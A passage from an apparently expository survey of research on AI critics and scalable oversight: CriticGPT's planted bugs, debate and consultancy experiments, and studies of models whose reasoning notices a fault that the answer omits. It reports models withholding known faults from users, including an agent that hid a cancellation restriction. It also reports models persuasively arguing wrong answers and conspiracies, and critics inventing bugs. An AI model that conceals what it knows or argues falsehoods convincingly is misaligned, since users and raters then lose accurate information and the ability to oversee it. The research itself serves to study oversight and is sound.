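This is best-of-N selection with N = 2. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly and its two attempts at a question are independent. Both answers are right in 25% of pairs and both are wrong in another 25%. The choice matters only in the remaining 50%, where one answer is right and one is wrong, so a perfect selector would be right 75% of the time. If choosing by the model's verdict gives the right answer in 80% of these mixed pairs, the final answer is right 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 65% of the time. If its critiques lead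 to the right answer in only 70% of mixed pairs, the figure is 60%, and the gap between detecting and explaining is 5 percentage points.

Selection has two advantages over scoring verdicts directly. It needs no threshold for calling an answer flawed, which makes it easier to compare models whose answers contain flaws at different rates. A model also can't score well just by recognising which questions are hard, because both answers address the same question.

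For summaries, models were better at detecting flaws than at explaining them, and this gap showed no trend across five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, but their ability to detect flaws seems to have improved at about the same pace. Letting a person see eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved the selection, but it still appeared to be worse than selection based on the model's own verdict.

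That comparison relied on human ratings as ground truth, and the assistance experiment had shown that raters miss flaws. Another test avoided this problem by using pairs of honest and misleading summaries. The model picked the honest one using either its verdicts or its helpfulness score for its best critique of each summary. Generating more critiques improved the second method, but its accuracy levelled off below that of the verdicts. This may be partly because the helpfulness score measured severity poorly, favouring nitpicks over serious complaints.

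The gap was also positive for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solution has to satisfy every condition in a list. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions, meaning that the model explained flaws better than it detected them. This is probably because a program with the correct answers checked each critique, so the model could guess at a flaw and have bad guesses thrown out, while its verdicts had no such check. Human raters would give a critic the same advantage wherever complaints are easy to verify.

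A positive gap doesn't prove that the model detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might instead recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often contain flaws. Its verdicts would then be right more often than chance, but its critiques would give a rater no useful information. In either case, the accuracy of a critic's verdicts overstates how much its critiques can help, as Kong and colleagues also found when newer models judged mathematical proofs.

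### Faults that the reasoning mentions and the answer omits

In 2022, researchers had to infer from a difference between scores whether a model had noticed a fault without mentioning it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions a fault that the answer leaves out.

In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) measured how often a model's answer fails to raise a fault that its reasoning identified. They used 4,623 requests for recommendations, each containing a planted fault. In one, the user wants a book with a font size above 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list font sizes. A panel of three language models judged whether the reasoning and the final answer each recognised the fault. Across 31,172 responses from seven models, the answer failed to raise the fault in 26.9% of the cases where the reasoning had identified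 it. The rate ranged from 19.9% for GPT-5.5 to 30.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The rate varied much more with the type of fault. It was 12.5% when the request depended on information the model did not have, but 73.2% when the user had left out something necessary. For example, one user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting without saying how much weight it must hold. A model might note in its reasoning that the weight is missing and recommend the stronger bench anyway, which some users would prefer to a question. So I would not treat all of the 73.2% as failures to report a problem.

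Answers mentioned the fault less often after the longest reasoning than after the shortest. In the 10% of each model's responses with the shortest reasoning, the reasoning identified the fault in 69% of cases and the answer mentioned it in 56%. In the 10% with the longest reasoning, the figures were 70% and 39%. Length itself may not be the cause, because difficult requests may lead to both longer reasoning and worse answers.

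These results don't apply directly to critics, because the faults were in a user's request rather than another model's answer, and nobody had asked the models to look for faults. A critic told to list every flaw would presumably omit fewer. Some omissions are also desirable, because a model may consider a possible flaw and correctly dismiss it. Measuring how much a critic withholds would therefore also require counting the false alarms in its reasoning about sound answers.

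Other work finds similar omissions in different settings. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer of an open-weight reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that noted a restriction on cancellations in its private reasoning but did not mention it to the user, who then confirmed the cancellation. Raters who read only a critic's final text could likewise miss relevant information.

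Reading the reasoning would not reveal everything, because in 11.8% of the cases with misleading hints, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models can reach the right final answer after researchers corrupt their reasoning, even when the question is removed so that the models can't simply start again. The models somehow correct for the mistake, but a reader may find no explanation of the correction.

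In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations reveal errors that the model doesn't report. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to predict whether the model's solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. For one small model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new problems. Results for four other models ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The small model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

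An AUROC of 0.95 suggests that the model contains a lot of information that doesn't show in its output, but much of that score may only reflect how hard each problem is. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the difference in the probe's scores was moderate, equivalent to an AUROC of roughly 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. They also used the probe for best-of-N selection, which removes the advantage of recognising hard problems, as it did in 2022. With three solutions, the probe's choice was right 58% of the time and a random choice 59%. With twelve, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. A probe like this could help developers decide which problems need more checking, but it would help a rater much less in choosing between two answers to the same problem.

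## Judges helped by an assistant that may argue for the wrong answer, 2022 to 2024

The summarisation experiment of 2022 couldn't show how often the critic misled raters. Researchers can measure this with questions that have an answer key. They give an assistant, either a model or a person, information that the rater lacks, and tell it which answer to argue for. They can then use the key to check whether the rater (called the "judge" in these studies) chose correctly and whether the assistant was arguing for the right answer.

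In consultancy, a single assistant argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two assistants argue for opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a kind of consultancy. The same is true of a rater with a single critic. If the critic has to criticize every answer, as the 2022 critic did, it acts as a consultant arguing for the wrong side whenever the answer is sound.

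Most of these studies use QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words, many of them science fiction. Judges can't know the answers from elsewhere because the stories are invented. Experimenters usually keep the right answer and one tempting wrong one, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

### Early results with written arguments

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about a story. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. They then gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds with the story. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had misled hurried readers and had also been judged the best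 decoy by careful readers. Workers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the excerpts for both sides, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. The excerpts seem to have helped, but the arguments added nothing.

One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), other writers added rebuttals and judges could abstain. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain, they answered correctly in 74.8% of cases without the arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, and incorrectly in 17.5% and 20.7%. The differences were not statistically significant, and neither suggests a benefit.

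These experiments can't separate the effect of good help from the effect of bad help, because every judge who saw arguments saw one for each side. The judges could also search the story themselves, so they had less reason to rely on the arguments.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat freely with a model that had no assigned side. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at the task than the participants but worse than experts. Participants answered four-option questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and from QuALITY, which had a five-minute limit.

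| | People alone | Best result from the model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Timed reading questions | 49% | 67% | 77% |

Bowman and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for cases where the model was wrong, but the totals give a rough lower limit for it. If the model favoured the right answer on 66% of the exam questions and people got all of those right, they would still have had to answer more than a quarter of the remaining questions correctly to reach 75%. So they must have overruled the model, or drawn a better answer out of it, fairly often. Some did this by asking about each option separately in a fresh conversation.

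The conditions were favourable, though, because participants saw the correct answer after every question, which could teach them when to trust the model. The results also cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant in each group of five because these two people scored higher alone (84% and 89%) than the model did. Leaving them out fits the purpose of sandwiching, but it removes the people a weaker assistant would be most likely to make less accurate, as detection software may have done to the most skilled mammogram readers.

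### Judges facing consultants and debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They assigned consultants a side at random, so consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. This was meant to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Judges saw only the arguments and short, software-verified quotations from the story. Most of the debaters and consultants were people, many from New York University's debate team.

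Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people and 74% of the consultancies. When the human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. If exactly half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, the overall 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, a gap of nearly 30 percentage points.

The judges' confidence was also a problem. Their score was log₂ *p*, where *p* was the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges with human consultants chose correctly 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, because confident mistakes lose many points. Putting 90% on the right answer loses 0.15 points, while putting 10% on it loses 3.3. Judges in debates averaged −0.89.

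The pattern was different when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 87% when it argued for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, and that judges who caught it in a lie could tell it was arguing for the wrong answer. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were only 76 of these sessions. Debates between copies of GPT-4 had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy.

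Stronger models changed this. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo and chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debates and 78% with consultants. On a separate set of questions, people without help were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was again low when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken judgements in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from such a consultant, compared with 52% in Michael and colleagues' study. Rebutting the consultant's claims would not have been enough in these cases, because the judge never saw the decisive quotation.

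Later work suggests that models no longer argue badly for false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models shifted average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. However, arguing against the theory produced more large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of arguing for it. The experiments measured belief, not accuracy on questions with verified evidence, but they give good reason not to assume that models still lie as poorly as GPT-4 did in 2023.

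The advantage of debate over consultancy has held up better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Both judges with mainstream views and sceptics were more accurate with debate, so the advantage extends beyond stories on which judges have no prior opinion. Consultancy also made some judges more confident in their wrong answers.

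It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the arguments. When Khan and colleagues used language models as judges, the models were most accurate with verified quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. This resembles the 2022 result, in which excerpts helped people but arguments did not. If the same holds for critiques, one that quotes the relevant evidence may help a rater more than one that explains the flaw well.

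### Persuasiveness as a predictor of accuracy

Khan and colleagues also made an early direct attempt to predict judges' accuracy from an assistant's persuasiveness, meaning how often judges pick the answer it argues for. Measuring persuasiveness doesn't require an answer key, so if it predicted accuracy, developers could use it to improve assistants on questions that nobody can yet answer.

They held a tournament between 20 versions of four language models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and gave each version an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

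1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Each version then debated a copy of itself on new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, but in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. Let *R* be the share of judges who accept a consultant's answer when it is right, and *W* the share who accept it when it is wrong. If each case makes up half of the total:

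- persuasiveness = (*R* + *W*) / 2
- accuracy = (*R* + 1 − *W*) / 2

In the human consultancies of 2023, *R* was about 88% and *W* was 40%, which gives a persuasiveness of 64% and an accuracy of 74%. If a more skilled consultant raised these shares to 94% and 60%, persuasiveness would rise to 77% and accuracy would fall to 67%. If judges always believed the consultant, their accuracy would be exactly 50%, so accuracy must eventually fall as persuasiveness rises, whatever the model. Before that point, accuracy can still rise if *R* grows faster than *W*. This may have happened in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where more skilled consultants who argued for a single turn made judges more accurate.

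Making both debaters more skilled helps the judge only if the right answer is easier to defend. Khan and colleagues found that it was, and that the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew with the debater's rating.

Their test with people only loosely supports the prediction. GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141, a version of Claude 2.1 had 79, and a version of GPT-3.5 had −60. Human judges were more accurate with debates by GPT-4-Turbo than with debates by either weaker model. But results for the two weaker models were very similar, even though their ratings imply that Claude should win 69% of debates between them. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them. The comparison also used different questions for the weaker models, and three debaters are too few to establish a trend.

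Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the test on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with language models as the only judges. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer did not clearly grow with debaters' skill.

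This is a reason to be careful with helpfulness ratings of critique models. A rater who calls a critique helpful may mean that she found it convincing, and when a critique model works alone, there is no opponent to point out a convincing mistake.

### Assigning the side or letting the assistant choose

In ordinary use, an assistant argues for its own answer rather than an assigned one, and a competent assistant is wrong less than half the time. To study this case, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing sessions, keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They also reused the debates, treating the debater who defended the model's direct answer as the one who had chosen a side. The model's direct answer was right on 88% of the questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of the questions without such a text, and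 71% of those with images.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when sides were assigned. When the assistant chose which answer to defend, consultancy gave higher accuracy on questions about a text the judge could not see, and the two methods were about equal on the other tasks for the strongest judge. Judges usually accept what a consultant tells them, which works well when the consultant is usually right.

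Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. Training the model on these judgements would therefore risk reinforcing its mistakes. Judges did slightly worse in debates than in consultancy when the chosen answer was right, but much better when it was wrong. On tasks without a hidden text, however, judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered alone.

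An experiment on fact-checking shows the same dependence with human judges. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to decide whether claims were true. The claims had been written to be deceptively hard, and half were false. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw the claim with a paragraph in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and explained it. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The last column below gives the accuracy calculated for a ChatGPT that was right for only half the claims, assuming that people's accuracy stayed the same both when it was right and when it was wrong.

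| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Overall | If ChatGPT were right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | 55% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 66.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 61% |

Overall, the explanations were as good as the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people did 14 percentage points worse with the explanations than with no help, which shows clear over-reliance. On these figures, explanations beat passages only if ChatGPT is right on more than about 70% of claims. A study in which the assistant argued for the wrong answer half the time would have favoured the passages, and one with a more accurate model would have favoured the explanations, even with no change in how people responded to right and wrong explanations.

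In practice, people's accuracy in each kind of case would probably change too. Someone who kept seeing wrong explanations might trust them less. The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people to judge without help. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers that the model had chosen than against wrong answers in general, and they suspect that the questions were harder. Assigning sides at random can therefore understate how much a wrong assistant would mislead people in real use.

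Assigning the assistant an answer to defend still gives more cases in which to see how judges handle arguments for wrong answers. On 100 questions, an assistant that chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time gives only 16 such cases, while assigning it both sides of every question gives 100. Weighting the results by how often the assistant is right when it chooses for itself then gives an estimate of accuracy in use, though this doesn't correct for differences in question difficulty.

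Si and colleagues also showed people two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false, much like a single-turn debate. This reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than with the Wikipedia passages. Adding ChatGPT's ordinary explanation to the passages didn't improve accuracy either. The clearest benefit of the ordinary explanation was speed, since people took about one minute per claim with it and two and a half with the passages.

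## Bugs planted in real code, the CriticGPT study of 2024

Unlike stories with multiple-choice questions, most of the answers that developers use for training come without an answer key. McAleese and colleagues took such answers from the data OpenAI collected for RLHF. They kept ChatGPT responses that were at least half Python and used only the largest block of code from each as the answer. Nobody had a list of the errors in this code, so the team paid people to insert bugs. They used these bugs to train CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, and to measure how many it caught.

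The study's participants were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. So they were the kind of rater a critic is meant to help, which is less clearly true of crowd workers reading science fiction.

### How the contractors planted bugs

The team called the procedure "tampering". A single contractor carried out every step:

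1. Take a question and ChatGPT's answer, and edit the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug in writing, as if catching it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. Run a current critic on the altered code three times and check that it misses the bug at least once. If it catches the bug every time, plant a trickier one.
4. Rate several critiques of the altered code.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that returns a list of *n* empty lists. The contractor changed it to repeat one empty list *n* times. The result looks identical when printed, but adding an item to any of the lists now adds it to all of them.

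The third step removes easy bugs. A bug passes if the critic misses it at least once in three tries, which happens with probability 1 − *p*³ if the critic catches it with probability *p* each time. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time would pass only 27% of the time, while one that it catches half the time would pass 87.5% of the time. The team did not strictly enforce the rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

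Recall on the planted bugs does not estimate the share of bugs CriticGPT would catch in use, because the contractors chose bugs that a model had already missed. That model was either ChatGPT or an early version of CriticGPT, since the team updated the critic twice while collecting the data. This selection probably lowers the scores of similar models. It should matter less when comparing critics with people, and if anything it favours the people, because nobody screened the bugs for whether people missed them.

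A planted bug might also be easy to spot for the wrong reason, such as a change of style in the middle of a function. To check, the team trained classifiers to tell altered code from sound code. Small models did poorly, and performance improved steadily with model size. The edits therefore left no trivial giveaway, though the larger models could have been detecting subtle traces of the editing as well as the bugs themselves.

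The classifier results are also relevant to the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them, which Saunders and colleagues had measured in 2022. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critics can evidently find bugs that a classifier misses, and the team concluded that training a classifier was a poor way to learn what a model knows.

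### Why a known bug makes ratings more consistent

The contractors would have found it difficult to rate critiques of unaltered answers well. A critique may make an obscure claim that takes a long time to check. It may also miss a serious bug that the rater missed too, so the rater will think it is complete. Many answers have no serious bug, which leaves little except style to separate a good critique from a bad one.

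When a bug has been planted, the rater has a description of it and only needs to check whether the critique mentions it. Contractors agreed with each other significantly more on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more on which of two critiques was better overall when the code had a planted bug than when it was ordinary code that had received a low rating. But the planted bugs were also more severe on average, so having a description may not fully explain the higher agreement in that second comparison.

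More consistent ratings seem to have improved training. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. These scores came from GPT-4 imitating the contractors' ratings, and the team reported no human ratings of these critics.

A rater who has read a description of one bug may also give a critique credit for mentioning it and not notice that the critique missed another. During training, contractors who had planted a bug ranked their own description of it alongside three model-written critiques, and they usually rated their own more highly than other contractors did. For the evaluations, the team made sure that nobody rated a critique they had written.

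### Four ratings and what they measure

Contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions.

| Rating | What the contractor decides | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion | Does the critique point out the bug described above? | Recall on one known bug |
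| Comprehensiveness | Does it leave out any clear and severe problem? | Recall on all serious bugs |
| Nitpicks and fake problems (two questions) | Does it contain at least one? | Precision |
| Overall quality | How good is it compared with the others? | A mixture |

Critique-bug inclusion is the most objective of these measures, but it covers only one bug per question. Comprehensiveness covers all serious problems, but it relies on the contractor's judgment because no one has a complete list of the code's problems.

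The questions about nitpicks and fake problems are similar to precision but not equivalent to it. Suppose each of a critic's complaints has an independent 10% chance of being false. A critique with one complaint then has a 10% chance of containing a false alarm, while a critique with four has a 34% chance. The critic's precision is 90% in both cases, but the longer critique looks worse. This matters when comparing critiques of different lengths, as the study often does.

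For the overall rating, contractors were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but they decided how much weight to give each quality. A critic could therefore win on this rating by finding more bugs, raising fewer false alarms or writing critiques that were more pleasant to read.

The team mostly reported how often one source's critiques scored higher than another's on the same code, counting ties as half. This reduces noise, because people are more consistent when comparing critiques side by side than when scoring them separately. But the results are relative, so if contractors prefer one critic's work 63% of the time, we still don't know how many bugs either critic catches.

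### Inserted bugs and previously detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested critics on two sets of code. Human Inserted Bugs contained tampered answers that they had held back from training. Human Detected Bugs contained unaltered answers that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. For both sets, contractors could see a description of the known bug when they rated critiques.

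The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the detected ones and harder for people to find, so the usual assumption of fault seeding, that planted and native faults are equally easy to find, does not hold here. They were also not necessarily bugs that a language model would make. Contractors chose what to plant and where, and because most of the training data came from the same process, CriticGPT adapted to their choices. Compared with ChatGPT, it did relatively better on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely planted.

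The detected bugs are natural errors, but only ones that a person had already caught. Neither set includes errors that ChatGPT made and raters overlooked.

Planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two on 42 hardware designs, with the specification and the correct version of the code held fixed. The natural bugs were mistakes by code-writing models, and the planted ones were made by software that changed a single operator or value. Twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Ten of the twelve missed more natural bugs than planted ones. A one-token change may be easy to see, whereas a model's own mistake sits in code that the model wrote to look right. OpenAI's contractors avoided such easy changes by testing their bugs against a critic, and may have made them harder to find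 than natural bugs.

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant bugs, in the hope that these would look more like models' own errors. Later work suggests that bugs a model plants on purpose differ from those it introduces by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent either introduce a bug deliberately or add a new feature, which they kept as an accidental bug if it broke an existing test. Most of the deliberate bugs involved either tracking a program's state or copying data. The accidental ones were more varied, and their mix of types was closer to that of bugs in human-written code. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 55% of the deliberate bugs and 41% of the accidental ones, but GPT-4o did worse on the deliberate ones (13% against 19%).

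The accidental bugs were not fully realistic, since they came with changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 in a standard set of real bugs. Fixing a bug when a test is known to fail is also a different task from noticing it, so results on fixing these bugs don't show how well critics would notice them.

People have trouble telling model-made bugs from real ones, at least when they see only a snippet. For *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience saw the corrected code and the error log, and labelled bugs as real or synthetic. They were right in 55% of 377 judgements. Looking realistic to a person is a fairly weak standard, though, because a critic might still find such bugs easier or harder to catch than real ones.

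Neither of OpenAI's test sets contains code that is known to be correct. A critic that found fault with everything would lose marks for fake problems, but nobody could calculate how often it objects to correct code. That rate varies widely between models. On Mahmud's full set of 114 pairs, eleven of the twelve reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. A test containing only faulty code would have made these eleven look about equally good.

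The answers were also short, and McAleese and colleagues studied only bugs that could be pointed to in a single place, not bugs spread over many lines or files. Those limits mattered in practice. OpenAI's later code reviewer drew on the study's methods, but *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT itself as unsuitable for deployment.

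### Critics against contractors

The team also had contractors critique the same code on their own. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about fifty minutes per answer, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. CriticGPT caught the most. The team estimated that, without the special training, a model would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT.

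Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on detected bugs. The lead may be smaller on detected bugs because CriticGPT had partly learned to find the kind of bug that contractors plant, or because detected bugs are easier for people. We can't tell from these figures how much of the lead depends on planting.

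The team read the human critiques to find out why people had done so badly. They blamed short reviews first, then gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and last the difficulty of the bugs. Contractors working alone made fewer comments than the critic models, so some of the models' advantage in recall may come from commenting more, just as larger test suites catch more faults. Contractors required to list at least four possible problems might have caught more bugs, but they would presumably have raised more false alarms too.

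Critiques written by people contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than those of either model. CriticGPT had substantially fewer than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues still considered the rate high. In one published sample, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. In the same critique, it objected that opening files in read-only mode ignores cases where someone needs to write to them. This is at best a nitpick, since the user had not asked to write to the files.

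### Searching for longer or shorter critiques

A critic that lists more problems will catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. The team wanted to choose the balance between the two without training a new critic each time. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), uses the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a highlighted passage quoted from the code.

It also uses the reward model from CriticGPT's training. As in ordinary RLHF, the team had trained this second model to predict contractors' overall ratings, and had then trained the critic to write critiques that it scored highly. In FSBS, a program forces the critic to produce highlighted passages and comment on them, drawing 28 samples in total for each answer. It then picks the critique with the highest value of:

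reward model's score + length bonus × number of highlighted passages

Suppose the search produces three critiques. The first has one highlight and a reward score of 2.0, the second has three highlights and a score of 1.6, and the third has six highlights and a score of 0.5.

| Length bonus | One highlight | Three highlights | Six highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2.0** | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | **2.5** | 2.3 |
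| 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | **4.1** |

With no bonus, the program picks the shortest critique, and with a bonus of 0.6 it picks the longest. Among critiques with the same number of highlights, it always picks the one that the reward model scores highest, so longer critiques chosen this way should contain less padding than ones the critic wrote after being told to find more problems.

McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which gave critiques at the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths found during the search. Their standard version of CriticGPT used the 50th percentile, with about four highlights per critique. On detected bugs, each increase in length made critiques more comprehensive but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented bug. Combining ordinary ChatGPT with the reward model worked less well.

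The search also made up for a weakness in the training. Without it, CriticGPT raised fewer spurious complaints than ChatGPT on detected bugs but could also be less comprehensive, partly because ChatGPT had received much more training. Even without the search, CriticGPT did better on both measures than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

The curve shows the available combinations but not which one to use. A long critique does little harm if raters can dismiss a false complaint in seconds, but if they tend to believe it, each extra complaint may turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. Finding the best setting would require collecting a separate set of ratings at each point on the curve, training a model on each set and comparing the models. The team considered this too expensive and said they did not know what balance was best.

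Selecting among 28 samples by predicted human rating also favours whatever contractors tend to reward, which could include false claims that sound convincing. Contractors who know about a planted bug are harder to fool about that bug, but knowing about it doesn't help them spot an invented problem elsewhere in the code. The search did produce a good trade-off when people rated the results, though those people came from the same pool of contractors and could miss the same errors.

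### Contractors working with the critic

In the test of human-critic teams, contractors started with a critique from CriticGPT and edited it. They often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

The results match this behaviour. Teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT by itself. Their critiques had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided contractors. People in the teams mostly filtered CriticGPT's output, which can raise precision but not recall. On detected bugs, the teams combined precision and recall better than CriticGPT alone could at any setting of the search.

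The improvement in precision is probably real, but deleting comments also shortens a critique, which by itself lowers the chance that it contains at least one false alarm. Even a contractor who deleted comments at random would appear to improve on this measure. However, random deletion would also have removed true complaints, and comprehensiveness held up, so this explanation is unlikely.

Raters preferred critiques by contractors using CriticGPT to those by unaided contractors 60.4% of the time on detected bugs. CriticGPT alone beat the unaided contractors 62.8% of the time. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that adding a person improved overall quality. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), described the first result as people with CriticGPT outperforming those without help 60% of the time. "Outperforming"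 here means that another contractor preferred the critique, not that assisted contractors judged more answers correctly.

Starting from a finished critique may also have discouraged contractors from looking for further bugs, which could explain why they added so few comments. Searching the image before seeing the software's marks had helped in mammography, but the CriticGPT study never had contractors review the code before reading the critique, so it can't show whether that order would have made the teams more comprehensive than the critic.

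OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes labelled answers wrongly after seeing a bug the critic had invented, but it did not say how often.

### Choosing between a working and a failing program

The study included one direct test of assisted accuracy, which McAleese and colleagues describe in an appendix. They took difficult competition-style programming problems, which have test suites to check whether a solution works. For each problem, they found one solution that passed and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution passed and couldn't run the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

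The critiques made no significant difference. The team suspected that the critic was too weak for the task. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to such hard problems, but had generated only one critique for each solution, and the critic failed to spot the bugs. They used an early critic and no search, so a later version might have done better.

The lack of correct code in the main test sets may also matter. When a rater compares a working solution with a failing one, a critic helps only if its complaints about the failing one are more convincing. A critic that raises equally convincing problems in both doesn't help the rater choose, however many real bugs it catches. Ratings of critiques on faulty code would not reveal this weakness.

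This single negative result with an early model doesn't prove that CriticGPT was useless for judging answers. But it is the only part of the study that compares people's judgements with an answer key. The main results cover how many bugs a critique mentions and how much people like it. Similarly, in 2022, model-written critiques helped raters find flaws in summaries but had no clear effect on how well they chose between answers.

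### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT's training answers that a first contractor had rated as flawless. Most of these were not code, so the critic had no specific training for them. Whenever it identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

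The fourfold difference in how often contractors noticed a serious problem can't be attributed to the critiques alone. Contractors saw critiques only for the first group of answers, and the critic had also picked out those answers as flawed.

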